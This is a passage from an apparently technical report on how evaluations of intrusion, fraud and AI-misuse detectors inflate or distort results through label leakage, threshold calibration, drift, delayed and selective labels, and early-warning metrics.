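
A large σ suggests that the common threshold suits some sources badly. The vendor still picks θ using labels from the benchmark, so some of the problem remains, but using one threshold for many datasets leaves much less room to fit the peculiarities of each.

### The best checkpoint or the best seed

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at several stages of training. They may also train it several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting weights and other random choices. A tester who scores all these versions on the test data and reports the best score is reporting the largest of several noisy measurements. If the scores are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of five will on average be 1.16σ above the mean, and the best of seven 1.35σ.

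The best score shows what the method can achieve with some luck. A developer has no labels for next month's traffic, so they can't tell in advance which version will score best.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, measured this effect in provenance-based intrusion detectors. These build a graph of how the programs, files and network connections on a computer affect each other, then look for unusual activity. Moon and colleagues read the released code of nine detectors and found that four use the test labels directly:

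| Detector | Use of the test labels |
|---|---|
| Orthrus | Picks the checkpoint that scores best on the test data |
| Velox | Picks the checkpoint that scores best on the test data |
| ThreaTrace | Retrains its models until test recall is above 80% and test precision above 70% |
| MAGIC | Picks the threshold that reaches a target recall on the test data |

MAGIC's own paper describes a different rule, based on false positives in benign data. A fifth detector, Kairos, uses fixed cutoffs of unknown origin. The other four detectors don't directly use attack labels from the test data to select a model or threshold.

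The problem also affects shared tools. In *PIDSMAKER*, Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) present a framework for comparing such detectors and warn that tuning thresholds by hand can amount to data snooping. Yet Moon and colleagues found that, for every detector it includes, the framework picks the checkpoint with the best test score.

The score in question is attack detection precision, or ADP. To calculate it, the tester sorts all the nodes of the graph by score and moves down the list, noting the precision so far and the share of attack campaigns with at least one correctly flagged node. If C(p) is the largest share of campaigns found at precision p, then

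ADP = the area under C(p), from p = 0 to the highest precision reached.

ADP needs no threshold, and a value of 1 means that the detector found every campaign without a false alarm. Datasets of this kind contain few campaigns, so moving one attack node up or down the list can probably change the ADP a lot.

Moon and colleagues trained Orthrus and Velox 40 times each on CADETS and THEIA, two recordings from simulated attacks run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each training run had seven checkpoints. The table shows the mean ADP under three rules for choosing one.

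| | Best checkpoint on the test data | Last checkpoint | Checkpoint that did best for the other 39 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.257 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.217 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.311 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Using the last checkpoint lowers ADP by 0.16 to 0.33, or roughly half. If training had simply gone on too long, an earlier checkpoint would have been better for all 40 runs, and a tester could have found it for any one run by looking at the other 39. Choosing checkpoints this way recovers very little of the difference (right-hand column), so most of the advantage came from picking the checkpoint where each run happened to score best.

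Orthrus was ahead on CADETS and Velox on THEIA under every rule, so someone choosing between them would have made the same choice but greatly overestimated how good the winner was. These four configurations also seem to be among the worst affected. Across 30 configurations, the last checkpoint had a lower ADP in 26, but the median drop was only 0.032. Many of the 30 had an ADP close to zero under any rule, so it couldn't fall much.

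Orthrus, Velox and the shared framework also report results from the best of five seeds. Moon and colleagues didn't measure the effect of that choice separately, but Zhao and Hassan's results suggest how much a seed can matter. Two of the network detectors they tested, Argus and Euler, set their threshold from a random sample of training events, so a new seed produces a new threshold. Over ten seeds, Euler's recall on one dataset varied by 70.4 percentage points. For Argus on LANL, up to 24 attack campaigns switched between detected and missed depending on the seed.

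Zhao and Hassan recommend choosing the calibration data once and stating which period they cover. This makes the result reproducible, though the threshold may still be wrong. In their LANL data, 12.5% of validation events were malicious, compared with 0.6% of test events. Such a change would badly affect a threshold chosen for its F1 score, but not one based only on benign scores, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

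### 994 alarms, seven of them correct

A precision figure can mislead for reasons unrelated to the threshold. ThreaTrace's reported precision on CADETS is 0.938, but Moon and colleagues found that only seven of its 994 alarms were on nodes that ThreaTrace's own label list marks as part of an attack, which is a precision of 0.007.

The difference comes from ThreaTrace's scoring rule, which counts an attack node as detected if it lies within two steps of a detected one and ignores any false alarm within two steps of an attack node. Under this rule, 12,847 of the 13,690 counted nodes are correct, although the detector never flagged most of them.

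ThreaTrace's broad label list covers 3.6% of all nodes, so picking nodes at random would have done better than 0.7%. With a narrower list of 46 attack nodes, nine of the alarms were correct, about 70 times as many as random picks would give. The detector may therefore be of some use, but an analyst can't tell from the 0.938 how many of the 994 alarms are worth opening. Someone testing a misuse detector would make the same mistake if they counted an alarm on a harmless conversation as correct because the same account ran a phishing campaign a month later.

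Moon and colleagues set out six reporting requirements, with the acronym STRICT:

- Strict labels: an alarm counts as correct only if the flagged item itself has the attack label.
- Top-B budgets: the report gives results for a fixed number B of the highest-scoring items, such as 100, separately from results at the detector's real threshold.
- Replicated members: the developers train the detector several times and report the average and the spread, as well as the best run.
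- Independent selection: they choose checkpoints, settings and thresholds without test labels, and state which data they used.
- Chronological splits: training data come first, then validation data, then test data.
- Transparent scores: they publish the scores, labels and settings so that others can recalculate the results.

By their own assessment, Moon and colleagues' study meets the first three in full and the other three in part.

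### Simple detectors under stricter rules

Tuning on the test data makes it hard to tell whether a complex detector is better than a simple one. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight provenance-based detectors in one framework and found that a simple neural network matched or beat the best of them on five of seven datasets. They also listed nine shortcomings in the field. These include thresholds set by hand, unstable results from identical settings, and components trained on test data, according to a summary in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025).

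The simple network was Velox, so the audit by Moon and colleagues qualifies this result too. Velox's code picked its checkpoint on the test data and also had a bug that gave the network information about each node's number of connections. The Velox figures in the ADP table come from a corrected version, which beats the more complex Orthrus on one recording and loses to it on the other. The comparison still supports the view that complexity often adds little, but less strongly than it first appeared to.

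In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) compared four learned detectors with a simple allowlist, which flags any program whose name or path didn't appear in the training data. They chose all checkpoints and thresholds without using the test period, and set each learned detector's threshold to the highest score among benign validation cases.

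The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four main datasets. On three of them every method did badly, with F1s of 0.006, 0.021 and 0.107 for the allowlist and lower scores for the others. On the fourth, Theia, the allowlist had an F1 of 0.273 and the best learned detector, Theseus, averaged 0.251. Theseus's results varied so much between seeds that this gap means little.

Guerra and colleagues then tried other thresholds on the Theia test data. At 0.6 times the original threshold, Theseus's F1 rose to 0.623, with a false positive rate of only 0.03%. Researchers who chose the threshold on the test data would therefore have reported an F1 for the learned detector more than twice the allowlist's. The 0.623 is good evidence that Theseus ranks programs well, but an operator using the original rule would have got an F1 of 0.251.

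That rule was very cautious, giving Theseus a false positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.24% for the allowlist, so comparing the two partly compares their levels of caution. An operator willing to accept 0.03% could have set the threshold for that rate on benign validation data, without any attack labels. This might have produced much of the improvement, as long as the benign traffic stayed similar.

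### Setting the threshold in advance

An honest threshold needs only benign cases from before the test period. The developer freezes the detector, scores n benign cases that played no part in training, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target false positive rate a, the threshold is the score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the next benign case comes from the same kind of traffic and there are no ties, it is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It lands above the threshold in n + 1 − k of them, so

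Pr(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ a.

With n = 1,000 and a = 0.1%, k is 999.999 rounded up, or 1,000. The threshold is therefore the highest benign score, and the probability of a false alarm is 1 in 1,001. With fewer than 999 cases, the formula gives a rank above n, so the developer doesn't have enough data to set a threshold for this target.

Moon and colleagues point out that if a detector always uses the highest validation score as its alarm threshold, its false positive rate depends on how much validation data there happened to be, so nobody has chosen that rate. When they used only part of the validation data for one CADETS model, without retraining it, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to as many as 464.

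The 0.1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With the highest score as the threshold, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds r is

(1 − r)^n.

For n = 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. To be 95% confident of staying below 0.1%, a developer needs

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

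The same calculation applies to checking a threshold on fresh data. About 3,000 benign cases without an alarm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If one case sets off an alarm, the tester needs about 4,700 cases, and with two alarms about 6,300. A test on 500 benign prompts can't support a claim of 0.1%, even if none of them sets off an alarm.

Using the highest of 3,000 scores as the threshold may greatly reduce recall, so more calibration data would help. With 10,000 cases, the rank rule gives the tenth-highest score, and a developer who wants 95% confidence would use the fifth-highest.

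These numbers apply to independent cases, and 3,000 messages from 100 users provide much less information than 3,000 messages each from a different user. If the target is a rate per conversation, each calibration score should be the highest score a conversation reaches at any turn in a replay. The calibration conversations should also be about as long as the live ones.

Undiscovered misuse in the calibration data can push the threshold too high. If one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. That conversation may well have the highest score, and the developer would then set a threshold that lets similar misuse through. Someone should read the top-scoring conversations before the developer sets τ.

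### When the benign traffic changes

The rank rule works only if new benign traffic resembles the calibration traffic, so drift breaks the guarantee. Suppose a developer calibrates on 10,000 benign conversations from one week with a target of 0.1%, and the tenth-highest score is 0.91. The following week a security course begins, and 5% of benign conversations now come from students writing practice phishing e-mails. The detector flags 4% of these and 0.1% of the rest, which gives

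0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.3%.

To measure recall, the tester also has 100 misuse conversations from the test week. All the figures are invented.

| | Calibration week | Test week, threshold kept | Test week, threshold chosen again on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| False alarms in 10,000 benign conversations | 9 | 30 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 0.09% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
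| Misuse caught, out of 100 | Not measured | 80 | 62 |

A tester who chooses the threshold on the test week reports 62% recall at 0.1% false positives. The developer actually had 80% recall that week, with three times the planned number of false alarms. The tester's report understates recall and hides the extra work for reviewers, so this kind of leakage can make some results look worse and others look better.

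*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) contains a real example, from AI-agent guardrails that compare texts for similarity. The researchers used a threshold that raised no alarms on 192 benign calibration replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. If new replies had been like these, we would expect about one false alarm or fewer in another 192. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 benign replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (36%). The stricter threshold had also cut the real failures it caught for Luna from 11 of 19 to 1.

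The researchers deliberately changed the templates and formats together, so this test is harsher than an ordinary week of drift. In an earlier evaluation, where the calibration and test data shared templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms, though it missed all 13 failures. The rates of 7.8% and 36% are therefore probably due more to the new material than to bad luck in the calibration sample.

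Testers can measure this kind of failure directly. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, proposes setting the threshold on one set of benign prompts and calculating the false positive rate on another:

realised rate = alarms on the second set / size of the second set.

The tester then compares this with the target. For a deployed detector, the most useful second set is the following week's benign traffic.

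If a developer recalibrates the threshold regularly, the test should do the same. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tests industrial intrusion detectors on a series of attack campaigns, using only earlier data to fit and calibrate the detector for each one. A test of a misuse detector can similarly set each week's threshold on benign traffic from the weeks before, then report recall and the realised false positive rate for every week. The security students would still cause extra false alarms in their first week. Their conversations would then enter the calibration data and raise the threshold for the second week, so the detector would miss some misuse that the earlier threshold would have caught.

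## How should a test treat labels that arrive late or never?

A developer who resets the threshold every week needs to know which of last week's conversations were benign, but often nobody knows yet. Victims may take weeks to complain, and some misuse is never discovered. Banks have long had the same problem with card fraud, and card-fraud researchers have measured how it affects detectors and their tests.

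### Two kinds of labels in card fraud

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a fraud-detection system modelled on one that a payment company uses every day. Software scores each authorised payment, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious ones. If a payment is fraudulent, they block the card at once and review its other recent payments, so one alert can produce several labels. These labels, which the paper calls feedback, are recent but scarce, because investigators can check only a few alerts a day. The study assumes they can check 100 cards.

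All other payments get their labels later. Some cardholders find a fraud on their statement and dispute it, and the bank takes time to process the dispute. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the bank treats it as genuine, so a fraud that everyone overlooked enters the training data as genuine.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a real bank took to block compromised cards after the first fraud. The bank had blocked only 1% within an hour, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use a simpler, fixed delay of 7 days, or 15 in a second set of tests.

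Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also use the budget of 100 cards to measure success. Their measure, card precision, is the share of checked cards that turn out to be compromised. If a day has 50 compromised cards and the investigators find 40 of them among their 100, card precision is 40%, and the highest possible score is 50%. Dividing by that maximum gives 80%, which is a fairer score on days with few compromised cards. But nobody knows how many cards were compromised until the complaints have arrived, so they recommend the adjusted figure only for tests on old data.

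### Training on each kind separately

They tested several ways of using the labels, with a dataset of 76.6 million online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Each day, a new model ranked the next day's payments. The table shows averages for the larger of their two datasets, with labels delayed by seven days. Alert precision is measured per payment instead of per card.

| Labels used in training | Alert precision | Card precision | AUROC |
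|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, in two models whose scores are averaged | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| All labels, as if known immediately | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, pooled in one model | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

The third and last rows show how much ignoring the delay inflates a test's results. Both models were trained on about a week of fully labelled payments, but the labels arrived immediately for one and after seven days for the other. A tester who assumed immediate labels would have reported an alert precision of 63% instead of 57%. In the smaller dataset, the figures were 58% and 50%.

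Training on feedback and delayed labels separately gave the best result. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues pooled them, the delayed labels far outnumbered the feedback. A model trained only on feedback learns to tell real frauds from payments that merely looked suspicious, the distinction that matters at the top of the ranking. This is probably why the feedback-only model raised more precise alerts than even the model with immediate labels for every payment. But it ranked ordinary payments poorly, so a tester who relied on AUROC would have put it last.

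Feedback is a biased sample, and statisticians often correct such samples by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of cases. Here the correction lowered the feedback model's alert precision from 73% to 68%, perhaps partly because it required a different version of the algorithm. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that the weights reduce the influence of the most suspicious payments, which the model most needs to learn from. Weighting is more useful for estimating recall than for training the model.

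### Predict first, train later

The standard way to test a detector that keeps learning is prequential ("predictive" plus "sequential") evaluation. The detector predicts each case before training on it. The idea goes back to Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. Dawid explains in *Prequential Analysis* that this method avoids over-optimistic results because no observation contributes to its own forecast.

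Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, define the prequential error after i cases as

P(i) = (1/i) × the sum, for k from 1 to i, of L(yₖ, ŷₖ),

where ŷₖ is the prediction, yₖ is the true label and L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. This average never forgets the mistakes the model made when it had hardly trained, so they recommend using only the last w cases or gradually reducing the weight of older ones. For misuse, the memory has to be long. If one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, a window of 1,000 conversations usually contains none, and recall is undefined.

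The simplest form of the method assumes that each label arrives before the next case. When labels are delayed, the rule in the first section means that on day t, the tester may train and tune the detector only on labels that had arrived by then. Ordering the cases by date isn't enough. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) measured the difference. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a detector appeared to catch 91% of malware when its training labels came from long after the files first appeared, but it caught 72% when the labels also had to predate the test files.

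This 19-point gap is much larger than the effect on card fraud, probably because the late malware labels were also more accurate. Virus scanners often miss new malware at first. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that scanners took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections.

For a misuse detector, the corrected test repeats these steps for each day t:

1. Release the labels that had arrived by the start of day t. A conversation that nobody has reported gets a benign label only when its waiting period ends.
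2. Train the detector and set the threshold using only the released labels.
3. Score the day's traffic in its original order and store every score and alarm.
4. Send the highest-scoring cases to review, up to the daily budget, and schedule their labels for the day the reviewers would have finished. All other labels keep their original arrival dates.
5. When a label arrives, compare it with the score stored in step 3, even if the detector has been retrained since.

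The tester calculates the results once the last day's labels have had time to arrive. Scoring with late labels isn't leakage, because the detector never receives them before it decides. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) follows the same rule as step 5 by keeping each prediction in a queue until its label arrives.

Step 4 is harder for AI misuse than for card fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could give each model feedback on its own alerts because every payment in the archive already had a label. A new misuse detector will flag some archived conversations that nobody reviewed, and reviewers have to label these before the test can continue.

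Recent fraud benchmarks follow parts of this procedure. *DynGraphAgentBench* (2026) divides its test period into eight windows, scores each window once and releases its labels two windows later. This keeps the order right, but the delay depends on the length of the windows, not on when someone confirmed each fraud. *SR-Fraud* (2026) replays nine weeks of real payments in order and hides the labels from the system that makes the decisions, but its test set contains every confirmed fraud and only a sample of the legitimate payments, so precision would be lower in live use than in the test.

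### Why recall falls as labels come in

Late labels can also distort the scoring if the tester doesn't wait long enough. Suppose 100 accounts misuse an AI system in one week. Investigators confirm 40 of them within 7 days, 70 within 30 days and 90 within 90 days, and never discover the other 10. The detector flags 45 of the 100.

| Time since the misuse | Accounts confirmed so far | Of these, flagged by the detector | Apparent recall |
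|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| 30 days | 70 | 42 | 60% |
| 90 days | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| All misuse, including undiscovered accounts | 100 | 45 | 45% (true recall) |

Reviewers open flagged accounts first, while unflagged accounts wait for a complaint, so the detector's alarms sped up confirmation. As a result, the detector had flagged only 6 of the 30 accounts confirmed between day 8 and day 30, even though it had not gotten worse.

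On a dashboard, these figures would show recall of 90% for last week and 50% for a week three months ago, which a developer could easily mistake for rapid progress even if nothing had changed. Comparisons between detectors would also be skewed. A new detector tested on the labels available after seven days would be tested mostly on accounts that the old one had flagged, and would get little credit for catching different ones.

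Delay causes this bias only when flagged and unflagged accounts take different amounts of time to confirm. If they took equally long, the first 40 would be a fair sample of all 100. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) simulated data in which positive cases took much longer to confirm than negative ones, whether or not the model had flagged them. In one run, measured recall was 86% when true recall was 71%, and they attribute the gap to the delay. But over 200 runs of another simulation with the same delays, the average error was only 0.3 percentage points, so chance may explain much of the first gap.

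The remedy is to choose one waiting period before the test and apply it to every week's traffic. Publishing recall after 7, 30 and 90 days also shows whether it has stopped falling. Even after 90 days, recall in the example is five points too high, and waiting longer won't reveal the last ten accounts.

### When only flagged cases get labels

Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases somebody chose to examine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning work on this problem to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Since at least 1983, medical researchers have studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

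If reviewers read only flagged conversations, they can calculate precision but not recall. The detector from the first section raised 1,080 alarms, caught 80 cases of misuse and missed 20. If it had missed 920, its recall would have been 8% instead of 80%, but reviewers would have read the same 1,080 conversations and found the same 80 cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on job advertisements. When a language model labelled an advertisement as remote work, it was almost always right, but checking only those advertisements would not have shown how many others it missed.

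Missing labels can also distort precision if the tester counts every unconfirmed alarm as false. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) tested a fraud detector at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company. In a case of card fraud, precision was 17% if only users in the incomplete police records counted as fraudsters. A review of flagged users who had no label raised the estimate to at least 87%. The reviewers presumably knew that the detector had flagged these users, which may have made fraud seem more likely, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

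### Random review of unflagged traffic

To estimate recall, someone has to look for misuse among the conversations that raised no alarm. If reviewers read a random n of the N unflagged conversations and find m cases of misuse, the estimates are

missed cases = N × m/n

recall = confirmed alarms / (confirmed alarms + missed cases).

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used this method to check a literature search. A second reader reread 122 of the 591 rejected papers and found that seven belonged in the review. Scaling up to the papers nobody had reread suggested about 21 more, which would mean the search had kept 98.6% of the relevant papers it found. A small sample was enough because almost 6% of the papers in it had been wrongly rejected.

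Mistakes are much rarer with misuse. The detector in the example missed 20 cases among 999,020 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of them, which would give an estimated recall of 100%. If it contains one, the estimate is 100 missed cases and a recall of 44%. Neither is close to the true 80%. From a sample with no misuse, reviewers can still conclude with 95% confidence that the detector missed at most about 300 cases, so its recall is at least 21%. To find ten missed cases on average, they would have to read half a million conversations, which would take one person about four years at one minute each.

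Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of the reviewers' time. Each case of misuse they find then has to count as

1/π,

where π is the probability that the conversation was selected for review. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 15 of the 20 missed cases. The reviewers read 5,000 of these, so each find counts as 4, and 5,000 of the remaining 979,020, so each find there counts as 196. They will probably find three or four cases in the first group and none in the second, which gives a recall of about 83% to 87%. But a single find in the second group would bring the estimate down to about 27%. Weighting helps most if missed misuse tends to score just below the threshold, and it provides little information about misuse that looks entirely harmless to the detector.

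A language model could review far more conversations than people can. But any misuse it overlooks stays undiscovered, and a detector built on a similar model may well overlook the same cases. Random review also means staff or software read the private conversations of people who have given no reason for suspicion.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought random checks unrealistic for card fraud. Investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each one takes time away from a suspicious payment. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, makes a case for them. In Deng's simulations, software may approve low-scoring payments without human review only if random audits show that few of them are fraudulent. On one set of online payments, with labels arriving three days late, the share of payments that people had to check depended on the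 audit rate as follows:

| Payments audited at random | Payments people had to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, there was too little evidence for the software to approve as many payments. At the higher rates, the audits took up much of the time. Late labels reduce the benefit of auditing because an audit takes time now but provides evidence later. On blockchain transaction data, the share of decisions that Deng's method could automate fell from 75% with immediate labels to 42% with labels that arrived seven periods late.

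These results show that audits can pay for themselves, but the best audit rate for AI misuse is likely to be very different, because 3.7% of the test cases in the payment data were fraudulent, several hundred times the rate of misuse assumed here. Deng also proves that audits of past cases can't guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it changes. Nobody has labels for today's cases yet, so the same audit record could come from a detector that still works or from one that has just begun to fail.

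### Planted test cases

The developer can instead add known cases of misuse to the traffic and count how many the detector flags. The effort this takes doesn't depend on how rare real misuse is. If the detector flags 80 of 100 planted cases, its recall on cases of this kind is between about 71% and 87%, with 95% confidence. If reviewers don't know which cases are planted, the test also shows how many they miss.

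People have to invent the planted cases, so the result may not apply to methods they didn't think of. A detector can also recognise planted cases by irrelevant features, such as the length of the session. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud by AI agents that spend money, builds attacks on top of clean sessions. Its developers then checked that a classifier could not pick out any type of attack from such features. A misuse test needs the same check, and the developer has to keep planted cases out of the training data and the precision figure.

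Random review and planted cases work best together. Planted cases measure recall on known methods fairly precisely, and even a small random sample may reveal a method that nobody thought to plant.

### How a ban removes later evidence

Suppose the detector raises an alarm at turn 5 of the payroll conversation and the developer closes the account immediately. The model never writes the false login page, no employee loses a password and nobody complains. If the user was preparing an authorised security exercise, the later messages that might have shown this are never written. Closing the account therefore prevents the evidence that would have shown whether the alarm was right. A reviewer can still judge the first five turns, but one who knows about the ban may simply agree with the detector.

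Alarms can also make recall look too low, whereas in the earlier example they led to faster confirmation and made it look too high. If a case counts as misuse only once harm has occurred, an alarm that prevents the harm also prevents the label, so the test does not count it as a correct detection.

Prati and de Faria simulated a similar loss of labels on 284,807 real card payments. They kept the labels for all payments the model approved, but for only a random 10% of those it flagged. Recall calculated from the remaining labels was 42 percentage points too low on average. Counting each labelled flagged payment ten times brought the estimate within half a point of the true value. But when recent payments were emphasised so strongly that the calculation effectively covered fewer than two frauds, the corrected estimate was 29 points too low on average and varied greatly between runs.

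They also tried filling in the missing labels with the model's own scores. When they calibrated the scores against labels that had already arrived, estimated recall was only one point too low, compared with 14 points too low with delayed labels. With uncalibrated scores, F1 appeared to be 0.947 when it was really 0.012, because every flagged payment had a high score by definition. Retraining a jailbreak detector on its own labels worked in JailbreaksOverTime, but scoring a detector against its own labels mostly measures how consistent its outputs are with each other.

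For an AI developer, keeping a random 10% of the labels would mean letting some flagged accounts continue, which may be acceptable for spam but hardly for malware. Silent deployment has the same drawback. It is safer to look for evidence that survives a ban, such as the account's earlier conversations, linked accounts and appeals. Appeals are an imperfect guide, since some honest users will leave without appealing and some dishonest ones will appeal.

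Past bans also affect later tests on the same records. If an old detector got an account banned at turn 5, the record ends before turn 6, when a new detector would have flagged it. Counting this as a miss would be unfair, so the tester should treat everything after the ban as unknown and report how many accounts this affects.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used an archive that contained further frauds on cards that would already have been blocked if the new detector had been running. A model given card numbers could have learned a card's number from its first fraud and then easily caught the rest, so they removed the numbers from its inputs. They considered deleting all payments on a card after its first detected fraud, but this would have left them with fewer frauds. A tester replaying AI traffic can avoid the problem by counting at most one detection per account and ignoring everything the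 account does after the alarm that would have closed it.

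## How can early warning be measured without rewarding late alarms?

Counting at most one detection per account shows whether the detector caught the account, but not whether it did so in time. Recall also ignores timing, so an alarm at turn 8 of the payroll conversation counts as much as one at turn 5.

AUROC doesn't help measure how early a warning comes. To calculate it for conversations, testers often reduce each one to its highest score at any turn. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call the result "trajectory AUROC". Reversing the order of the scores within every conversation wouldn't change the maximums, so it wouldn't change the AUROC either.

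### Delay, harm and false alarms

For a misuse episode, let o be the onset, a the first alarm and m the moment when the harm is complete. Three simple measures then cover most of what a developer needs:

delay = a − o

share caught in time = misuse episodes with o ≤ a < m / all misuse episodes

false alarms per 1,000 = 1,000 × benign episodes with an alarm / all benign episodes

Average delay weights every extra turn equally, although in the payroll conversation turn 7 matters far more than turn 6. Delay is also undefined for a missed episode. If the tester averages only over the episodes the detector caught, the detector can improve its average by not flagging the hard ones.

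The share caught in time treats harm as all or nothing. This works for a login page, which is useless until it is finished, but not for a user who extracts private data one record at a time. The false-alarm measure counts a two-turn chat and a 50-turn chat equally. Accounts have no natural end, so false alarms per day are easier to interpret for them, though that figure also rises with traffic.

A lower threshold usually makes alarms earlier and false alarms more common, so a detection delay means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. *Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark of simulated users who may enter a cognitive risk state, reports days from onset to first alarm alongside results at fixed false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The simulation sets the onset, so its timing is known.

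### Fawcett and Provost's curve

Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost faced this problem when detecting phone fraud. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997), they built profiles of customers' normal behaviour and looked for suspicious changes. Provost's slides *Activity Monitoring* (2001) describe a typical account whose owner calls from around New York. Starting at 1:45 one morning, someone else makes three calls from Boston within six minutes. The owner makes another call later that morning. The company needs to notice quickly that a second person is using the account, even if it doesn't classify every call correctly.

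In *Activity Monitoring* (1999), Fawcett and Provost proposed a general way to score such detectors. Provost's slides describe two scoring functions. One gives the benefit of a correct alarm, which can depend on the onset, the time of the alarm, earlier alarms and the data. The other gives the penalty for a false alarm. Provost advises counting false alarms per unit of time.

Their curve, the activity monitoring operating characteristic, has one point for each threshold:

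(false alarm rate, average delay)

A tester can then compare two detectors at the same false alarm rate. The lower curve is better, because it means shorter delays.

To draw the curve, the tester has to assign a delay to each missed episode. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021), a study of disease outbreak detection, uses the full length of the outbreak. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) counts from the start of a sensor fault to the end of the record, so the penalty depends on when the recording stopped. *EigenEvent* (2014), another outbreak study, assigns a delay of 14 days to any alarm after its detection period.

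All three conventions treat a miss like a very late alarm, which can hide large differences between detectors. Suppose every outbreak lasts 14 days and a miss counts as a 14-day delay. One detector catches half the outbreaks with no delay and misses the rest. Another catches all of them after seven days. Both have an average delay of seven days, but if the harm is complete by day 3, the first detector gives useful warning of half the outbreaks and the second gives useful warning of none. Reporting the share of outbreaks caught in time would show this difference.

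### Deadlines in eRisk

eRisk is a series of contests in which teams try to recognise depression and other problems from a person's online posts, which arrive in order. Its early-risk detection error averages this cost over all users:

- 1 for an at-risk user the system never flags
- L(k) for an at-risk user it flags after k posts
- c for a user who is not at risk but gets flagged
- 0 for a user who is not at risk and is never flagged

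The lateness penalty is

L(k) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − D)),

where D is a deadline, usually 5 or 50 posts. With D = 50, the penalty is 0.00005 at post 40, 0.5 at post 50 and 0.99 at post 55. It is therefore close to a step. An alarm at post 7 scores practically the same as one at post 40, and one at post 55 is almost as bad as a miss.

If every user has the same deadline, counted from their first post instead of from onset, a system that waits for evidence can't meet it when the first sign of trouble appears after the deadline, say at post 60. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests a separate deadline for each user. This would be fairer, but someone would have to set each deadline from that user's behaviour.

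The penalty for a false alarm, c, is another assumption. According to *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019), the pilot contest set c to the share of depressed users in the test set, 52 of 401, or about 0.13. Under this rule, flagging nobody gives an average penalty of 0.130 per user and flagging everyone at their first post gives 0.113, so flagging everyone scores better. If an AI developer copied the rule and one conversation in 10,000 was misuse, one miss would count as much as 10,000 false alarms. The rule also takes c from the test labels, which nobody has when the system makes its decisions.

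Latency-weighted F1 is meant to overcome some of these problems. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026), a report by one of the competing teams, gives it as

F1 × (1 − the median lateness penalty among correctly flagged users).

Misses lower the F1, so a system can't gain much by withholding alarms. But the median delay doesn't reflect how late the slowest alarms were. A system that flags 51 users immediately and another 49 a year later gets the same score as one that flags all 100 immediately.

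### How one hit becomes a whole detected attack

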